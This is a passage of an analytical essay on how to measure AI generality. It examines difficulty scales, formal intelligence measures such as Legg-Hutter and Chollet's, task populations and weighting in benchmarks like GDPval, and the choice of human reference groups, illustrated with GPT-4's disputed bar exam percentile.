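The iris experiment shows how much the choice of difficulty scale matters. The 419 programs had to identify the species of 150 flowers from four measurements, and the same answers were analyzed on two scales. On one scale, a flower was difficult if many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to other species. A neural network was then the most capable program, and a type of decision tree was the most general. On the other scale, a flower was difficult if a decision tree needed many steps to classify it. A linear discriminant, a simple statistical method, was then the most capable, and a support vector machine was the most general.

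People and machines can also find different things hard. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of planning a route through a set of points. People quickly find a nearly optimal shortest route if there are only a few points. When the goal is the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest remaining point. A program that uses this rule is solving hard problems on a scale based on human failures. If it fails at things people find easy, its generality on that scale will be low, although its failures might follow a regular pattern on a scale based on the computation each problem requires.

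A human scale is useful for people who have to decide when to rely on a system, because they can judge how hard a task is for humans. A scale based on the results of other AI systems is less stable. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, who derive difficulty from such results, acknowledge that their measurements may change when the set of systems changes. A scale based on the tasks themselves avoids this problem, but a scale for mazes can't compare the difficulty of a maze with that of an essay. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention one candidate for a universal scale, Levin's Kt, which combines the length of a program that solves a problem with the time it takes to run. They used it for the letter series, and it predicted fairly well which ones people found hard.

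*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the 2021 study, uses 18 scales instead of one. The scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of particular fields. A language model rated 16,108 test questions using a written guide that defines the levels of each scale. The researchers then plotted a separate curve for each demand for each of 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

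Zhou and colleagues rate the volume of work in a task separately from the reasoning it requires, because a single difficulty score would mix the two. Ten simple additions require no more skill at arithmetic than one, but a system that gets each addition right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

The profiles also help predict which questions a model will get right, including questions from new benchmarks. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4. A profile is more informative than a single generality score, but anyone who wants a single number still has to decide how to combine the 18 scales.

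### Does evaluation need a concept of intelligence?

The formula for generality uses only results and difficulties, so it does not depend on any theory of intelligence. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and argues that AI evaluation should drop the concept of intelligence and measure generality instead. The paper identifies three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that systems should handle many tasks, that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and that a real property called intelligence explains success. It argues that evaluation needs only the first.

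Part of their evidence is that language models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which many researchers treat as a test of intelligence, do not closely match the models' rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is a good reason not to treat puzzle scores as a measure of general usefulness, but it does not show that intelligence is an empty concept, since people's preferences may also be a poor guide to intelligence.

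They also offer a thought experiment in which three engineers design robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One prepares a robot for only two of the sports, and it fails at the third. Another tries to give a robot a single "athletic intelligence", but the sports make incompatible demands. The last designs for all three sports and succeeds, so one can aim for breadth without believing in a general ability. But this engineer knew all three sports in advance, so the example does not show how to measure generality without choosing a set of tasks.

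The mathematics has a more serious problem. Dhar and colleagues initially define generality as average performance over all tasks, which does not distinguish a specialist from an all-rounder. They then argue, correctly, that an average is not enough because two systems with the same average can have very different curves. They therefore define generality as 1/S and credit the formula to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but their S is different. It measures how far successes lie from their own average difficulty:

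S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes

By this formula, an agent that solves every task up to difficulty 10 has a spread of 9.1. An agent that solves only half of those tasks has a spread of 6.5, so it counts as more general. The steady and inverted agents from the earlier example both have a spread of 3.2, although one solves only the easy tasks and the other only the hard ones. The argument for measuring generality without a theory of intelligence does not depend on this formula, but anyone who applies that argument in practice should use the 2021 version.

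### The Legg-Hutter score

Some well-known formal measures of intelligence combine performance and generality in a single number. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or situation that a computer could simulate and that gives the agent rewards. The score for an agent π is:

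Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a complexity of 3 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with 13 bits.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a complicated formula also fits the series and gives 58. The score also rewards breadth. Deep Blue performs superbly at chess, a fairly complex environment, but badly elsewhere, so it scores lower than a very simple program that learns which actions tend to bring rewards.

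But the score does not show whether an agent earned it through breadth or through performance. Suppose one agent gets the full reward in an environment with a weight of 1/8 and nothing in two others with a weight of 1/16 each. A second agent gets nothing in the first environment and the full reward in the other two. Both add 1/8 to their scores, although the second agent succeeded in twice as many environments.

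Complexity is also different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter themselves describe an extremely complex environment that is easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) likewise criticises the measure for giving the simplest problems very high weight and for not actually measuring difficulty.

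The weights also depend on the computer language testers use to write the programs. Legg and Hutter argue that this makes little difference for reasonable choices, since a translation program of fixed length can convert one language into another. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that, for any single environment, testers could choose a language that makes an agent's performance there determine almost its entire score. Testers can only approximate the score, because no program can find K for every environment.

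Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still use the score in 2026 to explain how intelligence could keep increasing beyond the human level, but say that their use of it is "not literal". They add that the score applies to a learning method over its whole lifetime, so a fair comparison would assess a language model's design and training procedure, not the finished model. The Levels of AGI grid, in contrast, rates finished systems.

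### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet also considers learning more important than finished skill, but defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, the measure is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts to learn a task, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much a solution that works in training has to change to work in the final test. Chollet weights each task by its value to the evaluator, then averages the results over a chosen set of tasks. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, but one needs four times as much prior information and experience, that system scores a quarter as much as the other.

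The purpose is to stop developers from getting a high score just by adding data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet counts this as great skill with little ability to generalise. His ARC puzzles, which led to the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, present unfamiliar problems that require only basic knowledge of things like objects, numbers and shapes.

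Efficiency is separate from performance and generality. A system that does most human tasks well after enormous training could rate highly on both axes of the grid but score poorly on Chollet's measure, while a fast learner with little training could score well on his measure and rate low on the grid. Chollet's measure is impractical to calculate exactly because it defines priors, experience and generalisation difficulty using the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do with complexity.

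Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter most about which tasks to include. Legg and Hutter want a universal scale that covers every computable environment. Chollet replies that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids that result only because it counts some problems more than others. Chollet concludes that generality has meaning only within a chosen range of tasks, and that researchers can currently assess it meaningfully only for tasks relevant to people.

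## Which tasks should count?

A generality score is a percentage of some set of tasks. Before testers can report that a system does 90% of cognitive tasks as well as the median skilled adult, they need to define the task population, which is the full set of tasks the test represents, with a weight for each. The benchmark contains only a sample of these tasks. If nobody has defined the population, the pass rate describes only how the system did on the benchmark.

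There is no agreed population of tasks for testing general AI systems. Morris and colleagues consider it impossible to list everything a sufficiently general system could do, so they propose a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for adding tasks. A system could pass this benchmark and still fail at other tasks, but they argue that at some point the undiscovered failures are so specialised or atypical as to be "practically irrelevant". But whether a task is atypical depends on the population it is drawn from, since comforting a bereaved relative, for example, is rare in an office but not in a family.

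People also want the score for different purposes. Someone forecasting unemployment needs tasks that employers pay for, while a psychologist comparing machines with people needs tasks that isolate abilities such as memory. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) find four ranges of tasks in existing definitions of AGI: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. The definitions also differ on whether a system must already be able to do these tasks or only be able to learn them.

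### Four candidate populations

| Population | Where the weights come from | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental abilities | Testers' judgement | Abilities that many tasks draw on, paid or not | How abilities combine in long, messy tasks |
| Paid work | Wages or hours | Likely effects on jobs and output | Unpaid care, friendship, private study |
| Everything people value | No common unit | The widest range of human concerns | An agreed way to compare unlike tasks |
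| All computable tasks | A mathematical formula | Tasks that no human can do or has thought of | Any link to usefulness |

Morris and colleagues want a benchmark to cover language, mathematical and logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding of other people and oneself, learning new skills, and creativity. DeepMind's later list of ten faculties is similar. Such lists are short enough to manage, and a low score points to a particular weakness. But psychologists designed most tests of these abilities for people, and Morris and colleagues warn that the tests may not be valid for machines. For example, repeating a long string of digits shows that a person has a good memory, but a computer that can do it may still fail to retain what a customer asked for last week.

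An advantage of counting paid work is that wages can be used to weight the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues trace the idea of using paid work to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who proposed in 2005 that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people get paid for. Pay also reflects some abilities that aren't sold directly. Morris and colleagues note that artistic creativity produces books and films, and that emotional intelligence may help someone succeed as a chief executive. The boundary is still arbitrary in places, since helping a child with homework counts if a paid tutor does it but not if a parent does.

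Morris and colleagues favour tasks that people value in a broad sense, including for their social and artistic value. This standard fits the ordinary idea of general ability best, but testers would have no common scale for comparing a poem with a tax return, and people will disagree about who should choose the tasks.

The widest population contains every task a computer could simulate, as in the Legg-Hutter score. Genewein and colleagues treat "Universal AI", the ideal for that range, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. This avoids building human limitations into the definition, but the range is a much less attractive basis for a practical test because almost all of its tasks interest no one.

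### GDPval: a sample of paid work

Paid work is the easiest of these populations to sample because governments already keep detailed records of it. OpenAI used those records to build GDPval, a benchmark of office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they chose the tasks:

1. They selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024.
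2. Within each sector they looked for the five or so occupations with the highest total pay that were also "predominantly digital". A language model, GPT-4o, labelled every task in a US government database of occupations as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting them by relevance, importance and frequency.
3. This gave 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each, or 1,320 in total, based on their own work. They matched the tasks to the government database so that the set would cover most of each occupation's activities.
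4. Other experts reviewed each task, five times on average, and the writers revised it.

Each task is a request for a finished piece of work, often with reference files attached. In one, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone and monitor goes. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and the longest take several weeks.

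For the main results, experts in the relevant occupation compared models' work with a human professional's on 220 of the tasks, without being told which was which. A single comparison took over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each result. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons in which graders judged its work at least as good as the professional's.

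The graders agreed only 71% of the time, so one verdict on one task means little. They may also have guessed which work came from a model, since Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* suggests that graders may have preferred neatly laid-out work even when the content was no better, because GPT-5 scored much higher on spreadsheets than on plain text. The occupations that produce spreadsheets differ from those that produce plain text, which could also explain the gap. Presentation certainly had some effect, since GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when it was instructed to check its formatting and accuracy, but a client would care about presentation too.

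Scores have risen quickly. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By that December, GPT-5.2 had scored 70.9% (Arora, *GDPVAL*, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that by April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%.

GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is the share of comparisons with professionals that it won or tied, which does not put it at the 85th percentile of professionals. Two equally good professionals who tied in 20% of comparisons and split the rest evenly would each score 60%. The score also doesn't show the share of tasks on which the model matches professionals, because a model that wins 85% of comparisons on every task gets the same score as one that always wins on 85% of tasks and always loses on the others.

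The testing company Artificial Analysis runs newer models on the public tasks and has AI judges compare the results. It converts wins and losses into points using Elo, a rating system from chess. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error of the top six entries overlap, so their order is uncertain. The scores no longer compare models directly with people, because the current version fixes one DeepSeek model at 1600 points, whereas in June Artificial Analysis (2026) had set human performance at 1000.

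### What GDPval leaves out

GDPval excludes physical work and any task that requires extensive unwritten know-how, personal data, specialised company software or communication with other people. An occupation could qualify as digital even if up to 40% of its tasks were not, and GDPval leaves those tasks out. A model could therefore win every comparison for social workers without being able to do a social worker's job.

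The tasks are also unusually well specified because each request contains the full context. At work, people often have to find out what the problem is before they can solve it. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, models did worse. The Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, samples a different part of the digital economy.

GDPval's selection method excludes some occupations for reasons that have little to do with the nature of the work. A well-paid digital occupation is left out if its sector produces less than 5% of GDP or if five other occupations in that sector have higher total wages. Total wages affect only which occupations are included. Each occupation has 30 tasks in the full set and five in the public one, so two occupations count equally even if one has ten times the total wages of the other.

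### How weights change the score

Suppose a system passes 95% of office tasks but only 40% of tasks that involve learning something new or dealing with people. If office tasks get 80% of the weight, the overall score is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84%. If the two groups get equal weight, the same results give a score of 67.5%.

Published indexes depend on the same kind of choice. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index currently weights four categories equally. Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general abilities, with a total of 26.0. If knowledge work had 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the total would be about 34.8. If science had the 70% instead, it would be about 18.2.

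Changing the sample can also reorder the systems, even among tests of professional work. Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 sixth on its rerun of GDPval, third on a test of long business projects, and thirteenth on a test of legal work. Several OpenAI models rank above it on the legal test, but no OpenAI model is among the 15 entries listed for GDPval. A claim that a system is best at professional work therefore applies only to a particular sample of tasks. Changes to the sample also make it harder to follow progress. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis shifted its index toward tasks in which a model works through many steps with tools, and dropped a test that had become too easy. Differences between scores from before and after June 2026 partly reflect the change to the index.

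A less obvious problem is how to count tasks. "Prepare the annual budget" can be one task or ten, including collecting last year's figures, forecasting income and checking the totals. If every task has equal weight, splitting one into ten gives that work ten times as much weight relative to each of the others.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and a system passes five. If the testers split one of the passed tasks into ten parts, and the system passes them all, its score rises from 50% to 14 out of 19, or 74%. If they instead split a failed task into ten parts, and the system fails them all, its score drops to 5 out of 19, or 26%. Splitting can also give partial credit for a failed task. If a task requires all ten parts to be right, a system that gets nine right fails the original task but passes 90% of its parts.

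Testers can prevent this change in weight by basing weights on something that stays the same when a task is split, such as the hours people spend on the work or the wages they earn for it. The ten parts of the budget then share its original weight. Giving each occupation a fixed weight, as GDPval does, also keeps an occupation's total weight the same when its tasks are split, though someone could still increase the weight of accounting by dividing accountants into several occupations. With any of these weights, testers must still decide whether to count a near-complete budget as a success, which depends on whether the person who asked for it could use a budget that is nine-tenths complete.

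### Is generality always relative?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that task weights matter to the definition of AGI as well as to the design of benchmarks. On this view, "this system is an AGI" is incomplete, like "this town is 50 kilometres away". The claim also needs a set of tasks, a distribution that gives each task a weight, a measure of performance, and a budget of time and computing power.

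For a finite set of tasks, Majumdar's measure of generality is the weighted average

G = Σ μ(τ) Π(τ)

where μ(τ) is the weight of task τ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and Π(τ) is the system's performance on that task, from 0 to 1. A separate condition for breadth requires the system to reach a chosen standard on tasks that carry nearly all the weight. The share on which it may fall short is the tolerated failure rate, δ. To count as an AGI it must also meet eight other conditions, including quick adaptation and accurate confidence in its own answers.

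A short proof that generality is relative uses one task that the system does well and another that it does badly. The system passes if the first task gets all the weight and fails if the second does. The proof is correct as far as breadth goes, but it compares two populations of one task each, and nobody would use either to test generality. It shows that some choice of weights can change the verdict, but not that the choices people would seriously consider would lead to different verdicts.

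Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in task weights can undo a system's status as an AGI. But the theorem behind this claim guarantees a failure only if the change can be larger than δ, which is 10% under a rule that a system must pass 90% of tasks. Under that rule, a small change can undo the status only of a system near the pass mark. A system that passes 90.1% can lose its status if testers move just 0.2 percentage points of weight from tasks it passes to tasks it fails, while one that passes 98% keeps its status unless they move more than eight.

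Another, more useful theorem of Majumdar's is that if testers may choose any weights, the lowest average they can give a system is its score on its worst task, because they can put all the weight there. A system therefore meets a standard under every weighting only if it meets that standard on every task, which people would not do either.

Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" if they do not specify the tasks. That is a fair criticism of many forecasts, but it does not apply to one that names a benchmark or a population. Majumdar's own results allow claims about a stated range of distributions as well as a single one. For example, testers can check the claim that a system passes 90% of tasks under every weighting in which no category counts for more than half.

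The paper also uses Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of computation, to argue that no program could examine any system's code and always decide correctly whether the system is an AGI. Testers do not need such a program, because once they have fixed a population of tasks, they can estimate the pass rate from a random sample. If the true rate is 90%, a sample of 400 tasks will usually give an estimate within three percentage points of it. This margin does not apply to GDPval as a measure of the whole economy, because experts wrote its tasks from their own experience instead of drawing them at random.

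### Are people specialists too?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, object to generality as a goal. They argue that human abilities are specialised for the tasks that mattered to survival. People find walking and seeing easy, but these are hard to program, while chess is hard for people and easy to program. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, is good only compared with other people, since a program on an ordinary computer can play far better. They argue that people think of their own abilities as general because they do not notice the tasks they cannot do.

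The paper adds two arguments about machines. The first is the "no free lunch" theorem, which Chollet also uses against universal measures of intelligence. The second is that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist should do better at its own task. The paper's main example is AlphaFold, which was built only to predict protein structures. It suggests that a system that also had to fold laundry would probably predict them less well.

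They therefore propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast the system learns new skills.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their argument is stronger, because we can infer little about what someone can do from what they could learn in unlimited time.

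But a test of generality does not need people to be universal. The no-free-lunch theorem counts every possible problem equally, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks that interest people have a lot in common. Most involve language, objects, numbers or other people, and what a system learns from one can help with the next. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is stronger across human work, because the theorem is about all possible problems. GPT-5.5 did well across GDPval's 44 occupations, and OpenAI reports that a version of the same model found a proof of a long-standing claim in combinatorics. Broad competence is clearly feasible, even if a specialist might still beat the model at any one of these tasks.

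It is therefore legitimate to count only tasks of human interest. The resulting measure fully answers the question people usually ask, which is how much of what they care about a machine can do, though it does not cover every possible form of intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues call such a definition inconsistent because a limited range of tasks is not truly general. Their objection is mostly to the word "general", which can also describe breadth within a limited domain, as it does for a general hospital that treats only humans.

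They are right, however, that human interest extends beyond human ability. People would value a system that could find patterns in data too complex for anyone to analyse. It would get no credit for that if the population of tasks were limited to what people can already do.

Measuring adaptability also requires choosing tasks. The definition of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence covers tasks outside human ability only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. How fast a system learns on average also depends on what it has to learn and how much weight each task gets. Suppose system A needs 2 hours to learn a new office program and 10 hours to learn a new game, while system B needs 6 and 4. If office programs have 80% of the weight, A averages 3.6 hours and B 5.6, so A learns faster. If games have 80%, A averages 8.4 hours and B 4.4, so B learns faster.

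How fast a system learns also depends on what it already knows. A system that already knows a program needs no time to learn it, which is why Chollet's measure divides by prior information as well as experience.

Existing tests of adaptability also depend on these choices. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. This is strong evidence that Astra adapts quickly to environments of that kind. Measuring how quickly it would learn an unfamiliar job would require a different sample of tasks.

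Learning should be one of the tasks that count, but not the only one, as Morris and colleagues already recommend. Someone who needs a contract translated today cares whether a system can translate, not how fast it learns. But speed of learning may be the best guide to how well a system will do work that nobody has foreseen.

### What holds under any reasonable weighting

Even when only tasks of human interest count, people can disagree about how to weight them. Some conclusions hold under any weighting, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest category scores. Mistral Large 4, for example, would have scored between 13.0 and 40.6 however its four category scores were weighted.

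If people can agree on a range of weights, the overall score has narrower limits. Suppose everyone accepts that office tasks should get between 20% and 80% of the weight, with learning and social tasks getting the rest. The system that passes 95% of office tasks and 40% of learning and social tasks then scores between 51% and 84% overall. It qualifies under every weighting in that range if "most tasks" means more than half, and under none if it means 90%. The exact weighting matters only when the pass mark is between 51% and 84%. With a pass mark of 75%, for example, the system qualifies only if office tasks get at least 64% of the weight.

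A system that does better than another in every category is ahead whatever the weights, and a new version that improves in every category is real progress. The weights affect the ranking only when each system leads in at least one category. For example, a system that passes 85% of office tasks and 70% of the others beats one that passes 95% and 40% if office tasks have less than 75% of the weight, and loses if they have more. Testers should therefore publish results by category, so that readers can calculate totals with their own weights.

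A complete failure in one category also limits the total score. A system that cannot learn anything new can score at most 90% if learning has 10% of the weight, and at most 80% if it has 20%. If a system needs at least 90% to pass, testers who consider learning essential can exclude such a system by giving learning more than 10% of the weight. They need a separate minimum score for learning if they also want to exclude a system that learns badly but does almost everything else well.

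## Which people should AI systems be compared with?

After choosing the tasks, testers have to choose the reference group, the people whose results define the human standard. Many definitions of AGI say only "human". Majumdar calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison and rejects it as a definition, partly because the group is poorly defined. Such a comparison can still be measured if testers specify the reference group.

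The grid compares a system with adults who have the skill that the task requires. Burnell and colleagues prefer one group for all tasks, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (in the US, a completed high school education). They want a broad sample, but limit it to these adults because many real tasks need knowledge that people acquire through schooling and adult life. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as the standard. It explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults because it aims to define human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes the widest group, the entire world population.

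The choice of comparison group matters a great deal for specialised work such as reading X-rays, which hardly any educated adults can do, but it makes little difference for a task like retelling a story, since nearly every adult can do it.

### A new group for every task

The grid compares an AI system with people skilled at each task, such as radiologists for one task, translators for another and tax accountants for a third. A Competent AGI has to match the median member of the relevant group on most tasks, which hardly any individual could do.

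Suppose a fifth of adults have the skill needed for a typical task in the benchmark. Only half of them can be in the upper half of that group, so about a tenth of all adults reach the standard. On average, an adult therefore reaches the standard on about 10% of the tasks. Even if every adult had every skill, the average would be only 50%.

If adults can reach the standard on an average of 10% of tasks, at most a fifth of them could reach it on half the tasks, and at most a ninth could reach it on 90%. The shares could be that high only if everyone else could reach it on none. But people are good at different things, and few radiologists are also translators and tax accountants, so the true shares must be close to zero. A typical adult is unskilled at most specialised tasks and would get the grid's Emerging rating.

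Competent AGI is therefore more like a large staff of average professionals than like the "single human" with whom Genewein and colleagues compare it. They also say that a system performing at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

Comparing a system with skilled people still makes sense for anyone deciding whether to use it in place of a professional, but testers have to decide who counts as skilled. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 very hard cases from a medical journal. The system got 83% right, and doctors with textbooks and web search got 36%. But the doctors were generalists, and in hospitals specialists or teams usually handle cases like these (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). The result is strong evidence that the system beats generalists at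 such cases, but it doesn't give a percentile among the people who would normally diagnose them.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-documented dispute over a reference group concerns GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI launched in March 2023. OpenAI announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, and that its score of 298 out of 400 was in the top 10% of test-takers. OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles.

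Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the figure to charts for the February sitting of a similar exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Candidates in February also score lower, with a median of about 264 in the Illinois charts, against 282 in July. The same GPT-4 results give a different percentile in each group:

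| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the published mean for first-timers and a spread inferred from New York's pass rate. The last figure for the whole exam can be calculated from the one above it. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. So out of every 100 first-timers, about 69 pass, and 31 of those 69, or 45%, score below GPT-4. The paper's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, the value its conversion table lists for a score of 300.

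On the grid, GPT-4 would be Expert at this one task compared with February candidates, Competent compared with July candidates or first-timers, and Emerging compared with those who passed. Those who passed are the closest of these groups to "adults who have the relevant skill". GPT-4 would almost certainly be above the 99th percentile of the world population, because so few people have studied US law.

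According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion. Their paper mostly compared GPT-4's score with the average candidate's and mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote. Martínez reproduced their multiple-choice result almost exactly, at 75.6% correct against 75.7%, but had less confidence in the essay marks. The graders had no formal marking scheme or official training, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample good answers that had no published marks.

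The instructions given to the model mattered as much as the reference group. When simply asked to answer each question, GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed, those scores rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this part of the exam. A percentile therefore depends on the test conditions for both the people and the model.

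### The median on every test is not the median person

Using one representative sample for every task avoids the changing standard, but testers can still misread the results when they combine several tests. Suppose they measure the ten faculties in DeepMind's framework. Half of people reach the median on each one. If the faculties were independent, 1 person in 1,024 (½ to the tenth power) would reach it on all ten.

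People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so abilities are not independent. A correlation of 0 between two abilities means one gives no information about the other, and a correlation of 1 means people rank in the same order on both. The table shows how the result changes with the correlation, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation.

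| Correlation between abilities | People at or above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.8 | About 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

The figure for a correlation of 0.5 can be derived by giving each person eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve. Each of the ten test scores is one of the first ten numbers minus the eleventh, and sharing the eleventh number gives the scores a correlation of 0.5. A person scores above the median on all ten tests only when their eleventh number is the smallest. This happens for 1 person in 11, because any of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest.

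A person with a median overall score will therefore usually be above the median on some tests and below it on others. A system that scores at the median on every test has an ordinary total, but its scores are much more even than most people's. Burnell and colleagues count any score below the median as a significant weakness. With a correlation of 0.5 between tests, ten people in eleven have at least one such score. The criterion helps identify what a system does badly, but a system that fails it is not necessarily less broadly capable than a typical person.

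The gap is even wider for another hypothetical system that Burnell and colleagues describe, which scores at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. If scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, only about 1 person in 100,000 would have that profile, although 1 in 100 reaches the 99th percentile on any one faculty.

Testers can make a fairer comparison by giving the same people all ten tests and counting on how many tests each person reaches the median. They can then compare a system that reaches seven medians with the distribution of those counts. If different people take each test, testers cannot calculate these counts or the correlations between test scores.

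*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the benchmark of unfamiliar games, uses a similar composite as one of its reference points. Its "best first-run playthrough" adds up the fewest actions anyone needed on each level. The best results on different levels can come from different people, so it's possible that nobody played that well throughout. The official score uses a median for each level instead.

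### How many people to test

A small sample of people may include no top performers. Each randomly chosen participant has a 99% chance of being below the true 99th percentile, which is the threshold for the grid's Exceptional level. With 100 participants, the chance that all of them are below it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A system could then beat everyone in the sample and still fall short of the level. About 300 participants are needed to reduce the 37% chance to 5%.

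Even a sample of 300 people gives only a rough estimate of the 99th percentile. If testers use the third-best score as their estimate, it will fall between about the 97.9th and 99.7th percentiles of the population in nine samples out of ten. Similarly, the median score of 100 participants will usually fall between the population's 40th and 60th percentiles, and the median score of 400 will usually fall between the 45th and 55th.

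To use the grid, testers would need a sample of this size from every skilled group. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks, paid its experts $200 for each task they finished. At that rate, having 300 experts finish each of 100 tasks would cost $6 million, and tasks that take several days would cost far more.

Real baselines are usually much smaller. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best human attempt as the standard. On average, the better of two randomly chosen people is at the 67th percentile of their group, and the best of ten is at the 91st. A quarter of the time, both people in a random pair are below the median. "Better than the best human attempt" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried.

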